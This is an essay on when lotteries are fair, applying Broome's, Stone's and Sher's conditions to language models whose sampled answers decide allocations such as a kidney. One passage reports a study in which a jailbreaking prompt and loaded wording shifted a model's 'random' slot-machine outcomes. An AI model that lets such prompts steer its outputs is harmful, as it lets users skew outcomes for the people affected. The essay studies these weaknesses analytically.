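Peter Stone's *Three Arguments for Lotteries* examines three arguments central to Jon Elster's book *Solomonic Judgements* (1989): that lotteries are useful when reasons don't settle a question, when fairness calls for them, and when they improve people's incentives. Stone concludes that all three depend on what he calls the sanitizing effect, which is that a lottery keeps bad reasons from influencing the result because it uses no reasons at all.

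A doctor choosing between two equally needy patients might favour the one who is more charming or reminds him of his sister. If he draws lots, neither fact can make a difference. Drawing lots also removes the incentive to flatter or bribe him, since he can't affect the result.

A lottery excludes good reasons as well as bad ones, so it makes most sense when the good reasons don't settle the choice. Jølstad (2023) discusses a similar proposal in health care, where some people suggest a lottery to preserve impartiality when the main criteria for setting priorities produce a tie.

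*Lotteries, Justice and Probability* (Stone 2009) sets out three conditions for a just allocation among people with equally strong claims: efficient outcomes, fair outcomes and fair treatment. Fair treatment depends on the allocator's intentions, so it can't be judged from the final allocation alone. If a doctor gives a kidney to A rather than B because he likes her, the outcome is the same as if A had won a draw, but a draw would have treated B fairly.

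When one patient needs the kidney slightly more, there is still a good reason to choose that patient, so Stone's account does not support a draw that might go the other way. In his view, a weighted lottery is a strange compromise, because the doctors use their judgment to set the odds and then accept a result that may contradict it. The weights can also let bad reasons back in. An official who dislikes C could lower her claim from 0.2 to 0.1, cutting her chance from 20 to about 11 per cent, and this might be harder to detect than an outright refusal.

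Stone's later work accepts lotteries in slightly more cases. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book *The Luck of the Draw* holds that a lottery is proper when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones it excludes. A town whose housing officials take bribes might therefore allocate flats by lot, even though some families need them more than others. But this argument depends on the officials being untrustworthy, and it would no longer apply if the town hired honest ones. On Broome's account, a family with a slightly weaker claim should have a chance even if every official is honest.

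The main positions give different advice about two patients:

| Claims | Weighted lottery | Draw only near the cutoff | Equal chances for equal claims | Keeping bad reasons out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal draw | Equal draw | Equal draw | Equal draw |
| Slightly unequal | Nearly equal draw | Nearly equal draw | Stronger claim wins | Stronger claim wins, unless bad reasons are the greater danger |
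| A life against a finger | Very uneven draw, unless the greater good overrides fairness | Stronger claim wins | Stronger claim wins | Stronger claim wins, unless bad reasons are the greater danger |

### Which chances have to be equal

Good intentions don't guarantee equal chances. An honest doctor could toss a coin that, unknown to anyone, lands heads 70 per cent of the time.

Something similar may have happened in two American draft lotteries. *Let them Eat Chances* (Wasserman 1996) begins with Elster's account of the legal challenges to them in 1940 and 1970. The law required a random selection, but the birth dates came out in clusters that would have been extremely unlikely if the officials had mixed the lots fully. Nobody seems to have suspected that the poor mixing was deliberate, or that anyone knew about it or believed it would help or hurt a particular group. Elster asks whether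 such a selection would be unfair.

If fairness depends on keeping bad reasons out, it is hard to see what was unfair about the draft lotteries, since no bad reason affected the results. George Sher's *What Makes a Lottery Fair?* (1980) proposes, roughly, that a draw between people with equal claims is fair if nobody with a stake in the result can control it. The draft lotteries seem to pass that test too.

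For Broome, the answer depends on what a chance is. Once a coin has landed under a cup, the result is fixed, but someone who hasn't looked has no more reason to expect heads than tails. Chance in this sense depends on people's evidence, so the men in the draft had equal chances as long as nobody knew how the lots were lying. In a physical sense, poor mixing may have made some dates more likely than others to come up early.

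Equal evidence is probably enough to make a single draw fair, since a man who didn't know where his date lay in the container had no reason to prefer another date. It is less clear that equal evidence is enough if officials keep using the same container. Someone may eventually notice the pattern and exploit it, and even if nobody does, the same people may keep losing.

Lack of control also isn't enough to make a tie-break fair. Suppose a hospital breaks every tie by alphabetical order, under a rule that an official with no interest in the matter wrote long ago. Nobody controls the result, but a patient called Young will always lose to one called Adams. Broome can easily explain why this is unfair, because Young's claim never gets even a chance. Stone could object that surname order is itself an irrelevant reason for preferring Adams, but that would mean a good draw needs more than an allocator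 without favourites.

### What a chance is worth

Sceptics doubt that a chance can satisfy a claim at all. Wasserman's title, "Let Them Eat Chances", plays on "let them eat cake", the proverbial reply to people who have no bread. A patient who loses a draw for a kidney still needs one, and having had a 50 per cent chance of getting it doesn't treat her illness. She dies just as she would have if the doctor had simply picked the other patient.

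The obvious reply to the sceptic is that people want the chance before the draw. The patient would protest if the hospital left her out, and she would give up a good deal to be included. But the sceptic can say that she values the chance only because it may lead to a kidney. A lottery ticket is worth money before the draw for the same reason, yet nobody thinks that the holder of a losing ticket has received part of the prize.

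On Stone's account, someone sceptical about the value of chances can defend the lottery without treating a chance of treatment as a surrogate for treatment. When claims are equal, the losing patient has an answer to why she lost, whether or not her chance was worth anything. Even after the draw, she can't complain that the doctor preferred someone more charming.

The dispute over whether a chance can stand in for satisfying a claim matters more when claims are unequal, because the case for a weighted lottery then depends on a chance doing so. If a chance does nothing to satisfy a claim, the person with the weaker claim benefits from the lottery only if she wins, and then the person with the stronger claim goes without.

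On a middle position, a chance has some value but never enough to justify a less fair outcome. If it is fairer for the kidney to go to the patient with the stronger claim, the hospital should give it to her, and chances matter only when the possible outcomes are equally fair. This would support equal draws between equal claims and rule out weighted ones. Defenders of this position must explain why even a large chance for one person never makes up for a very small unfairness in the outcome.

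In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal asks whether it is fair to spend an entire HIV budget on prevention because it is more cost-effective than treatment, when this would leave people already infected without hope. If chances matter in themselves, these patients can object that the policy leaves them with none. If only outcomes matter, someone who will become infected without the prevention programme has as much at stake as someone infected now, even though nobody can yet identify her.

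Broome's best evidence is the case of equal claims, where nearly everyone thinks the losers should have had a chance. But Hooker and Stone can both explain that judgment without appealing to surrogate satisfaction. To show that chances satisfy claims, Broome needs cases of unequal claims in which a weighted draw seems fairer than giving the good to the stronger claimant. Near-ties are his most promising examples, but these are also the cases where people are least sure that the claims differ.

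### Conditions for a fair draw

These accounts suggest six conditions, some of them disputed:

1. Several people have claims to a good that they can't share. Broome, Hooker and Stone all support draws in this situation, at least when the claims are equal. Hooker adds that people can often share a good that seems indivisible, for instance by taking turns or by selling it and splitting the money, and that a lottery is appropriate only when no such arrangement is possible.

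2. The odds fit the claims. This condition comes from Broome, and Jain and colleagues give it a formal version. Equal odds for equal claims are common ground, but unequal odds for unequal claims are disputed. Hooker would give the good to the person with the stronger claim, and so would Stone unless bad reasons are likely to distort the decision.

3. Bad reasons don't influence the draw. This is Stone's condition, and none of the others has cause to reject it. They disagree about whether it fully explains why a draw is fair.

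4. Nobody with a stake in the result controls it. This is Sher's condition, and it is also widely acceptable, but the draft lotteries and the alphabetical rule raise doubts about whether it is enough.

5. A single draw settles the matter. This follows from the conditions on odds and control rather than from any one author. Suppose the landlord draws lots among three equally deserving applicants for his empty flat, but secretly draws again if his friend loses. The friend's chance rises from 33 to 56 per cent, although each draw on its own is perfectly random.

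6. The decider adopts the draw on purpose, for a reason that he can state. Stone's emphasis on intentions supports this, as does Creel and Hellman's point that a lender can have a good reason for choosing a random procedure. If people also know the odds, the draw is a declared lottery. This condition is disputed, because if a chance really does satisfy a claim, it should do so even when the decider has randomised by accident.

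## Judging a case and sharing out a scarce good

The argument for drawing lots starts from a shortage, as when a hospital has to allocate one kidney between two patients. The landlord is asking a model to assess a single case, and no other tenant loses her home if it tells him that eviction would be wrong.

One way to tell judging a case from sharing out a scarce good is to ask whether everyone could get the favourable decision if everyone deserved it. A hundred tenants could all keep their homes, and a court could acquit a hundred innocent defendants, but a hundred patients can't share one kidney. A strong new claim also hurts the other claimants only when they are competing for a scarce good. A new patient in urgent need lowers the other patients' chances of a transplant, while a new defendant with a perfect alibi makes no difference to the defendant in the next courtroom.

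### Why a court shouldn't draw lots

Jain and colleagues defend weighted lotteries for scarce goods but think it would be unfair to randomise criminal verdicts. In their view, claims are comparative and can depend on there being something to share out. The best candidate has no claim to a job at a company with no openings, but may have the strongest claim once a vacancy appears. A criminal court, by contrast, must consider each defendant separately, respecting their procedural rights and trying to find out whether the accusations are true. Jain and colleagues warn that using their methods in criminal justice could wrong defendants.

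The conclusion is plausible, but "unfair" can't have Broome's purely comparative meaning here, because defendants don't have competing claims. Rights, which don't depend on comparing people, explain the wrong better. If an innocent defendant has a right not to be convicted, a court that gives her a 70 per cent chance of acquittal has not respected that right.

Broome's theory also explains why a chance of acquittal is no substitute for an acquittal. The hospital offers each patient a chance because it can't give the kidney to both. A court can acquit every innocent defendant, so it has no reason to offer them only a chance of the acquittal they are owed.

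Stone argues that a lottery keeps bad reasons out of a decision, and that argument could still apply if the judge takes bribes. But deciding cases by coin toss would convict half of all innocent defendants, so it would improve only on a very bad judge, and an honest judge would be better than either.

### What sampling costs in accuracy

Random verdicts also produce more mistakes. In the earlier 70/30 example, the likelier verdict was right 70 per cent of the time and a single sample only 58 per cent. More generally, if a model gives its likelier verdict with probability p, and that verdict is right with the same probability, a single sample is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². Sampling therefore loses:

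p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

| Split | Likelier verdict is right | Sampled verdict is right | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60/40 | 60% | 52% | 8 |
| 70/30 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| 75/25 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 90/10 | 90% | 82% | 8 |
| 99/1 | 99% | 98% | 1 |

This formula also gave the average loss from a weighted lottery between two claims. In the lottery, accepting that loss gives the person with the weaker claim a chance. An assessment has no second claimant to benefit, so sampling verdicts on 1,000 questions that each split 70/30 would add about 120 wrong verdicts without giving anyone a fairer share.

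The calculation assumes that each question has a right answer, that the model's split matches its accuracy, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The second assumption is doubtful for moral questions, because nobody has an agreed set of correct answers to check the model against. If the likelier verdict is right with some other probability q, the loss becomes:

(1 − p)(2q − 1)

If a model splits 95/5 and its likelier verdict is right 70 per cent of the time, sampling lowers its accuracy by only 2 points, because it rarely gives the other verdict. Sampling helps when the likelier verdict is right less than half the time. For example, if a model splits 60/40 and its likelier verdict is right 40 per cent of the time, a sample is right 48 per cent of the time. Anyone who knew this could do better by always choosing the rarer verdict, which would be right 60 per cent of the time.

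When one mistake is worse than the other, the best verdict can change, but sampling still isn't the best policy. Suppose that wrongly evicting a tenant is three times as bad as wrongly letting her stay, and that eviction is acceptable with probability 0.7. Always evicting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, and never evicting has an expected loss of 0.7, so the landlord should let her stay even though eviction is probably acceptable. Following a verdict sampled 70/30 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, which is a weighted average of the other two and so can't be lower than both.

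### When neither verdict is better

If the reasons are evenly matched, or the question has no right answer, sampling doesn't reduce accuracy. But that alone doesn't make the draw fair, because there may be no one for it to be fair to.

Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, mention an unpublished experiment that isolates this situation. A doctor who can't decide between two treatments for one cancer patient tosses a coin. The participants strongly disliked this, even though no other patient was competing for anything. Their dislike doesn't prove the toss was wrong, since tossing a coin might be a harmless way to stop deliberating when delay would hurt the patient. But the doctor could also tell her that the treatments look equally good and ask which she prefers.

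An assessor often has such alternatives. An adviser can report that both answers are defensible, which may be the most accurate answer. A criminal court with evenly balanced evidence has to acquit, because the prosecution bears the burden of proof. The hospital has no such alternative, because the kidney will be wasted unless somebody gets it.

### David Lewis's penal lottery

Criminal law seems to let chance affect how severely it punishes people. The philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), imagines two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy. They are equally malicious and try equally hard, but Dee hits and Dum misses. The law puts Dee to death for murder and gives Dum a short prison sentence.

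Lewis finds it hard to justify the difference. The two men are equally wicked and equally dangerous, and the law has the same reason to deter both. Success may be some evidence that an attempt was wholehearted, but Lewis considers it very unreliable. Even if a criminal's age were better evidence of wholeheartedness, he argues, it would still be unjust to punish older attempters more severely for their age.

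He then offers a new defence, which is that the law is running a lottery in disguise. Imagine a court that punishes every attempted murder by imposing the risk that the attacker imposed on the victim. Someone who created an 80 per cent risk of death would draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw would mean execution. Lewis changes this system one step at a time:

1. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret.
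2. The official announces the result at once, but it takes effect only if the court convicts.
3. Winners get a short prison sentence, so that a conviction always has consequences.
4. A re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and the attacker loses if the stand-in for the victim dies.
5. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment, so the attacker loses if the victim died.

The last version has the same results as existing law. Lewis sees no significant difference in justice between each version and the next, so he concludes that the existing practice is just only if the lottery with straws is also just.

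Lewis examines that lottery in a debate between two voices, "Yes" and "No", over whether it treats equally guilty people equally. Yes argues that they all face the same odds, and that fortune, not the court, makes their fates unequal. No replies that the court hands them over to fortune. Yes then points out that people already accept lotteries as equal treatment when a benefit or burden has to be distributed and can't be divided. Lewis thinks Yes is winning the argument, but that "truth and justice are still somehow on the side of" No. He suspects the existing practice is unjust and admits he doesn't understand why.

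No has a better reply, based on the difference between allocation and assessment. People draw lots for an indivisible burden because they can't divide it equally. But a court can give Dee and Dum the same moderate prison sentence, which is Lewis's own comparison. Lewis partly anticipates this reply. Yes adds that people also accept lotteries when division is possible but costly, and Lewis notes that a prison costs much more than a gallows and some straws. No then has to argue that saving money isn't a good enough reason to let chance decide who dies. That seems right, but the objection then depends on how much equal punishment costs.

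Lewis's historical example, the execution of one mutineer in ten, is closer to a true allocation. An army that executed every mutineer might have no regiment left, so if it insists on executions, it has to choose among equally guilty men.

Even if the argument for Lewis's penal lottery succeeds, it doesn't support finding people guilty at random. In his lottery, the court must establish guilt before the result of any draw can count. Chance then affects only how much a guilty person suffers, and everyone exposed to it is supposed to deserve to be. When a model's sampled verdict is "at fault", chance may have determined the finding itself, and the person may have done nothing wrong.

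### Judges who disagree

Asylum decisions are also assessments, because officials must decide whether each applicant qualifies for protection. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) showed how much the result in the United States could depend on who decided. In one regional office, 60 per cent of the officers approved Chinese applicants at rates more than 50 per cent above or below the office's average. Individual officers' approval rates for these applicants ranged from zero to 68 per cent.

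TRAC's more recent *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) also shows large differences between judges. It uses court records collected by a research centre at Syracuse University and covers six years of each judge's decisions. The widest gap was in San Francisco, where one judge granted asylum in 97.1 per cent of cases and another in 4.8 per cent. If both had heard the same cases and granted asylum at these rates, they would have disagreed on at least 92 per cent of them. By comparison, two samples from one model choosing between two verdicts disagree at most half the time on average.

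But the two judges heard different cases, and their grant rates are the extremes for the whole court. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* cautions that decisions naturally vary because cases differ in merit. Grant rates can also hide disagreement, since two judges who each approve half of the same applicants might approve opposite halves.

The gap may not describe the present courts either. TRAC (2026) reports that 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned during the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, about 38 per cent of the number employed beforehand. In June 2026, the courts denied 94 per cent of asylum cases. Two judges who each deny 94 per cent of the same cases can disagree on at most 12 per cent of them. They would look very consistent, but both could still wrongly refuse the same refugee.

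In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish differences between judges from "occasion noise", which is variation in one judge's decisions from one occasion to another. Occasion noise corresponds to the variation in one model's answers when it is sampled repeatedly. The asylum figures mostly resemble differences between separately trained models instead. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of everyday quarrels, those differences were much larger than the variation in a single model's verdicts.

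### Whether human inconsistency excuses a model's

A company could argue that societies that tolerate this much variation among human judges shouldn't object to a model that changes its verdict in one case out of twenty. This is a reasonable reply to someone who cites consistency as a reason to keep a less consistent judge. It is a weaker defence of variation that the company or the user could easily remove.

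People tolerate inconsistent judges partly because the alternatives are impractical. A judge who decided the same case fifteen times would remember the earlier hearings, and assigning fifteen judges to each case would be very expensive. But the landlord can put his question to a model fifteen times in a few minutes.

People also don't simply accept variation among human judges. Schoenholtz and colleagues recommend better training for asylum adjudicators and more effective and independent review on appeal. They don't recommend enforced quotas, which could equalize judges' grant rates without making the judges agree about who qualifies.

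Human variation also isn't a lottery. Jain and colleagues note that judges disagree about the same case and depart from their own earlier decisions in similar ones, but deny that this can replace a deliberate draw. Social biases may concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups, and nothing makes the odds match the strength of people's claims. In the asylum study, Schoenholtz and colleagues found that the chance of success depended strongly on whether the applicant had a lawyer, and also on the judge's gender and previous career. Female judges granted asylum at a rate 44 per cent higher than male judges. A model's random number has no such connection with the applicant, although the model's odds may still be biased.

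Courts have punished judges for using chance openly. Keren and Teigen describe a Michigan judge who tossed a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. The state's supreme court publicly reprimanded the judge. A New York judge was censured for tossing a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. If he had picked 30 days on a vague feeling, probably nobody would have noticed, though the defendant might have had no better explanation for the extra ten days.

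This could be hypocrisy about hidden chance, but a judge who deliberates can at least notice a reason that matters, and an appeal court can examine the reasons he gives. Neither is possible if he decides by tossing a coin. A language model falls between the deliberating judge and the coin, because each sampled answer may come with reasons that a reader can check, but chance partly determines which reasons appear.

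### A moral question that hides an allocation

People sometimes ask for a judgment when the underlying problem is a shortage. Suppose an employer can afford to keep only one of his two employees and asks a model which of them to let go. Perhaps neither deserves to lose the job, although he may want to hear which one does. He would have to let one go however well they both worked.

The question still involves several assessments. The model can be right or wrong about how well one employee does the job, or whether the employer has promised that employee anything, without considering the other. Random errors in these assessments do the same damage as in any other. The allocation begins when the employer compares the two claims. If the claims are equal, Broome, Hooker and Stone would all support drawing lots.

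A small change can turn the question back into an assessment. If the employer asks whether to dismiss one employee for theft, the two employees aren't competing, and both can stay if neither stole anything. An examiner assesses essays when any number of students can get the top grade, but she also allocates top grades if a rule limits them to a tenth of the class. Tax officials assess whether a person has paid enough, but allocate audits when they have too few inspectors to check everyone.

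The wording of the question therefore doesn't determine whether choosing by chance could be fair. When an employer asks a model only "Which of them should I let go?", it may be unclear whether anyone has to be let go, and a clarifying question would help.

### How people see decisions by chance

People often reject a random draw even when they agree that the reasons are equal. Keren and Teigen's main example was an accident that leaves a woman of 69 and a man of 32 in need of the only intensive-care bed. The man caused the accident, but he has longer to live. Some participants judged whether the arguments for each patient were equally strong, while others chose between saving the woman, saving the man and tossing a coin. Further experiments divided participants in the same way but used other decisions. Nearly all the participants were students in the Netherlands.

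| Decision | Participants | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care bed | 119 | 59% | 17% |
| Intensive-care bed, asked what was fairest | 90 | 76% | 36% |
| Kidney | 152 | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name comes first on an article | 127 | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 159 | 42% | 52% |

The gap was large when a life was at stake but not statistically significant for the two less serious decisions. Some participants may have hoped that further thought would reveal a better argument, but those who saw only the version with two middle-aged women and nothing to separate them still rated the coin's fairness at just 3.5 out of 10. Those who had already seen the case of the man and the older woman rated it 5.3.

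Keren and Teigen call coin tosses "inappropriate but fair", which fits these ratings only in a narrow sense. Participants most often ranked the coin as the fairest of four random methods. They seem to have accepted that it gives both patients the same chance, but they didn't think this made it a fair way to decide who lives.

The wording also mattered. Only 30 per cent chose to "toss a coin" for the bed, but 67 per cent chose to "use a random device", and 78 per cent chose to give both patients an equal chance. Either people support the principle but dislike the coin, or they hadn't pictured what an equal chance would involve. Either way, a single survey question is a poor guide to whether the public accepts lotteries.

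Participants were more willing to accept a coin flip when the doctor had a reason to be biased. In a version of the kidney case, the coin flip's average acceptability rose from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10 when one patient was a distant relative of the doctor. This fits Stone's account of lotteries, although the support for equal chances also fits Broome's.

Chance was also unpopular as a way to settle disagreements between algorithms. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed 358 adults in the United States. Each read about one of eight uses of AI, such as finding tumours or selecting taxpayers for audit, and learned that two equally good models sometimes disagreed. The respondents then compared ways to handle those disagreements, two at a time. When a human expert was one of the two options, they chose the expert 79.5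 per cent of the time. The figure was about 60 per cent for training a more complex model, about 42 per cent for keeping the original model, and 27.9 per cent for a random outcome.

The preference for the original model over a random outcome is puzzling because, as Meyer and colleagues point out, someone who encounters the system once can't predict the result either way. They suggest that people may be imagining repeated encounters, or may value a predictable and accountable system. Either explanation would count against a model that gives different verdicts on the same case, but the survey didn't include a question about such a model.

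Learning about the disagreements didn't significantly change how fair people found the AI systems overall. Respondents became slightly less confident that the decisions would be good and fair, but slightly more willing to call the use of AI appropriate. They strongly preferred human experts, but that doesn't show experts would be more consistent, as the asylum figures make clear.

Before seeing the list of options, respondents had described in their own words what should happen when the models disagree. Only ten proposed leaving it to chance. Five of them had read about a free upgrade to first class, and the others about overbooked flights, tax audits or early access to a shopping app. Nobody suggested it for finding tumours, putting employees on probation or removing fake reviews. This is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that chance seems more acceptable for sharing something out than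 for judging a case.

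## Whether a sampled verdict meets the conditions of a fair lottery

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. One is a 32-year-old woman with two dependents, and the other is an 18-year-old with none. Neither drinks alcohol. A doctor who can't decide describes them to a language model and gives the kidney to the patient it names. This allocation meets the first condition for a fair draw, which is that several people have claims to a good they can't share. The other five conditions concern the draw itself.

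In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to choose between two such patients, and gave them 13 other cases in which the patients differed in age, drinking or number of dependents. Each model answered the cases 60 times at a temperature of 1, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. GPT-4o gave the kidney to the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it to the 32-year-old in 97 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to a lottery, choosing the 18-year-old in 65 per cent of runs and the 32-year-old in 35 per cent.

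### Odds that fit the claims

People disagree about whether having dependents strengthens a patient's claim. But odds of zero, 35 and 97 per cent can't all match the strength of the 32-year-old's claim, and her odds would depend on which model her doctor happened to use. The temperature setting also affected them. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o gave her the kidney in four runs out of ten, although nothing about either patient had changed.

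Some of the temperature effects in these data are not credible. In two of the 14 cases, nearly every model reversed its choice between temperatures 0 and 1 and reversed it again at 2. Temperature alone can't cause these reversals in a one-word answer, because it never changes which answer is more likely. In one of these cases, the models also appeared to favour the heavier drinker at 0 and 2, against their usual preference, so the researchers may have listed the patients in a different order in those runs.

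The best defence of a model's odds is that they come from a vast amount of human writing, including arguments about who should get scarce treatment, and so may roughly follow the strength of the reasons. They do in clear cases, where one patient was better placed in every respect. Typically over 90 per cent of people chose that patient, and the models reliably did the same. Hooker would be satisfied with this, since he thinks the stronger claim should win, but Broome thinks the weaker claimant should have a chance too.

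In harder cases, the odds seem to depend more on the model than on the people affected. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) gave 32 open models dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail, and recorded the probability p of each model's preferred choice. It measured confidence as (2p − 1)², which is 0 for an even split, 0.16 for 70/30 and 1 for certainty. Confidence varied more between models than between the nine moral questions, such as whether to save the younger people or the larger group. Most models in the Gemma family were very confident whatever the question, while the Llama models tended to be unsure. People, by contrast, strongly prefer to save more lives but are much less certain whether the car should swerve or stay on course. If a model's odds followed the strength of the reasons, they should vary with the question in a similar way.

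Models also tend to be more one-sided than people on questions that divide people. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, with an average of 32 human verdicts on each. They asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable. For the GPT models, the average gap was 0.25, rising to about 0.34 where people were almost evenly divided. If people split 50/50, a gap of 0.34 means the model split 84/16. Some of this gap is sampling error, since two samples of 32 from the same 50/50 distribution would differ by about 0.10 on average. But Russo and colleagues also found that on the most divisive dilemmas, the models often defaulted to one verdict, usually "acceptable".

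These dilemmas call for assessments, and it isn't obvious that matching human disagreement would make an allocation fairer. A model that matched it perfectly would give the same odds as following the recommendation of a randomly chosen person. Each opinion would then have a chance proportionate to the share of people who hold it, whereas Broome's lottery gives each candidate a chance proportionate to the strength of their claim. If 70 per cent of people would give the kidney to the 18-year-old, they may all think that the 18-year-old's claim is only slightly stronger, in which case Broome's odds would be close to even.

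Adding noise to a model doesn't solve this either. Kwon and colleagues randomly switched off a tenth of the attention weights, the numbers that control how strongly a model connects one part of a text with another. This brought 24 of the 32 models closer to average human preferences, probably because noise weakens preferences that are too strong. But it weakens them whether or not they have a good basis, so it can't make the odds follow the claims.

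### Bias that no single answer reveals

Stone's condition is that bad reasons must not influence the draw. The random number that selects each token meets this condition, but the model's probabilities may reflect facts that should not matter, such as which patient the doctor described first.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found this kind of influence when they repeated an earlier study of self-driving car dilemmas. Besides the relabelling effect mentioned earlier, swapping the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" between the two scenarios noticeably changed a model's apparent preferences. The original study had also distributed the groups of people unevenly between the labels. If elderly people appear more often under "Case 1", a model that tends to answer "Case 1" will seem to have a preference about the elderly. When Oh and Demberg balanced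 the data, some models showed no significant preference on several of the moral questions and chose more or less at random.

Dickerson and colleagues tested the order of the patients directly:

| Model | Answers that differ from the model's usual choice | Cases (of 14) in which reversing the order changed the usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.2% | 2 |
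| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4% | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.2% | 5 |

Repeated sampling rarely changed these models' answers, but changing the order of the patients sometimes did. This happened when the patients differed in their number of dependents, a factor on which the models had no common view. In a separate set of comparisons, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to choose between a younger patient who drank heavily and an older one who rarely drank, both in the same general health. When each comparison came in a fresh conversation, both models always chose whoever appeared as "Patient A".

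If a model favours the patient listed first and the hospital lists patients alphabetically, the model in effect breaks ties by surname, though the doctor sees only a sensible-looking recommendation. The hospital could toss a coin to decide whom to list first. If the model favours the first of two patients 70/30, each then has a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 chance of being chosen. The chances would also be equal if the model always chose the first patient, so the fairness comes entirely from the coin.

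Random order doesn't help if the model responds to something about the patient, such as a foreign name. Suppose two patients have equal claims, but a name shifts the odds from 50/50 to 60/40. Each answer will still give a respectable reason, and none will mention the name. The patients see only one answer, while an auditor would need about 200 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift at the usual level of statistical significance, and nearly 800 if the shift were only to 55/45.

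A defender can say that the patient with the foreign name still has a 40 per cent chance, whereas a prejudiced doctor might have given her none. The same argument favours a lottery when officials take bribes. But the hospital could also toss a fair coin, which would give her a 50 per cent chance.

### Asking a model to pick at random

To avoid these problems, the doctor might tell the model that the claims are equal and ask it to choose at random, but the request doesn't make the model's probabilities equal.

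In their master's thesis *Prompting Luck*, Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander (2026) tested how evenly a model picks numbers. They replaced the random number generator in a simple slot machine with gpt-oss:20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The machine had three reels, each showing a number from 1 to 10. An ordinary random number generator produced a 10 in 10.3 per cent of cases. The model did so in 1.7 per cent of cases in one mode of play and 8.8 per cent in the other. When the instructions called 10 a lucky number, the figures rose to 15.9 and 15.3 per cent. An unrelated mention of "10 o'clock" had no such effect.

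The instructions also affected how often the player won. In one mode, the model produced 1,029 wins when the prompt explained the player's credits, but only 11 when it gave no context. In the other mode, a jailbreaking prompt, which tries to talk a model out of its normal rules, produced 312 wins, while most other prompts produced almost none.

This was one small model choosing numbers, and a larger one choosing between two patients might do better. Still, the result suggests that sampled verdicts may not meet Sher's condition that nobody with a stake in the outcome should control it. A phrase that raises one patient's chance from 50 to 60 per cent gives her an unfair advantage, even if the person using it can't dictate the answer. Most users won't know which phrases have that effect, so for them the draw may be as unpredictable as the badly mixed lots in the American draft. But they can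 find out by experimenting, which nobody could do with the draft.

A biased model can still produce a fair draw. The doctor could put the same request to it in two fresh conversations, use the first answer if the two differ, and start again if they agree. If the model picks A with probability p, then "A, then B" and "B, then A" each have probability p(1 − p), so both patients have the same chance whatever the bias. At 70/30 this takes between two and three pairs of answers on average, but at 99/1 it takes about 50. The method requires p to stay the same throughout, and the doctor could get the same result faster by tossing a coin.

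### Asking again until the answer suits

Most chatbots have a button that generates a new answer to the same question. If a verdict has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A user who keeps pressing the button until he gets a verdict with a probability of 0.3 will succeed within five tries 83 per cent of the time:

| Probability of the wanted verdict | 1 try | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
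|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

The person who presses the button can skew the lottery without being dishonest. Suppose the odds are even, but the doctor has a slight preference for patient A that he hasn't noticed. He accepts every answer that names A. When the model names B, the answer seems off to him half the time, so he runs it once more and accepts the result. A's chance is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. The doctor would probably call this double-checking, and in an assessment it would be good practice. But an allocation between equal claims has no right answer to check for, so rerunning only answers that name B moves some of B's chance to A.

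Sampling does not force the doctor to ask twice, and a hospital could require him to accept the first answer. That rule would be hard to enforce if he used an ordinary chatbot, because he could delete the conversation or use another account. Someone who tosses a coin alone can also repeat the toss in secret, so people who care about the result want to watch.

In the kidney cases above, regenerating the verdict would often have achieved little, because the models rarely departed from their usual choice. A verdict with a 3 per cent chance on each try has only a 14 per cent chance of appearing within five tries. Reversing the order of the patients would sometimes have been more effective, at least with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a hospital that records only the number of attempts would miss the reordering.

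### Reasons for an outcome that chance decided

The remaining condition is that the decider uses the draw on purpose, for a reason he can state. The doctor doesn't meet it, because he thinks he is taking advice. The company that runs the model chose to sample its answers, but not as a way to allocate kidneys.

The model's explanation makes this worse. In one run, the model may recommend the 18-year-old because a young patient has more years to gain. In another, it may recommend the 32-year-old because two people depend on her. Both facts are true in every run, so neither can explain why the recommendation changed. If the hospital tells the 32-year-old that she lost because the other patient was younger, it misleads her.

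The loser of an open lottery knows what she could challenge, such as the odds or how the hospital held the draw. But a patient who receives the model's argument instead may waste her appeal disputing the importance of age.

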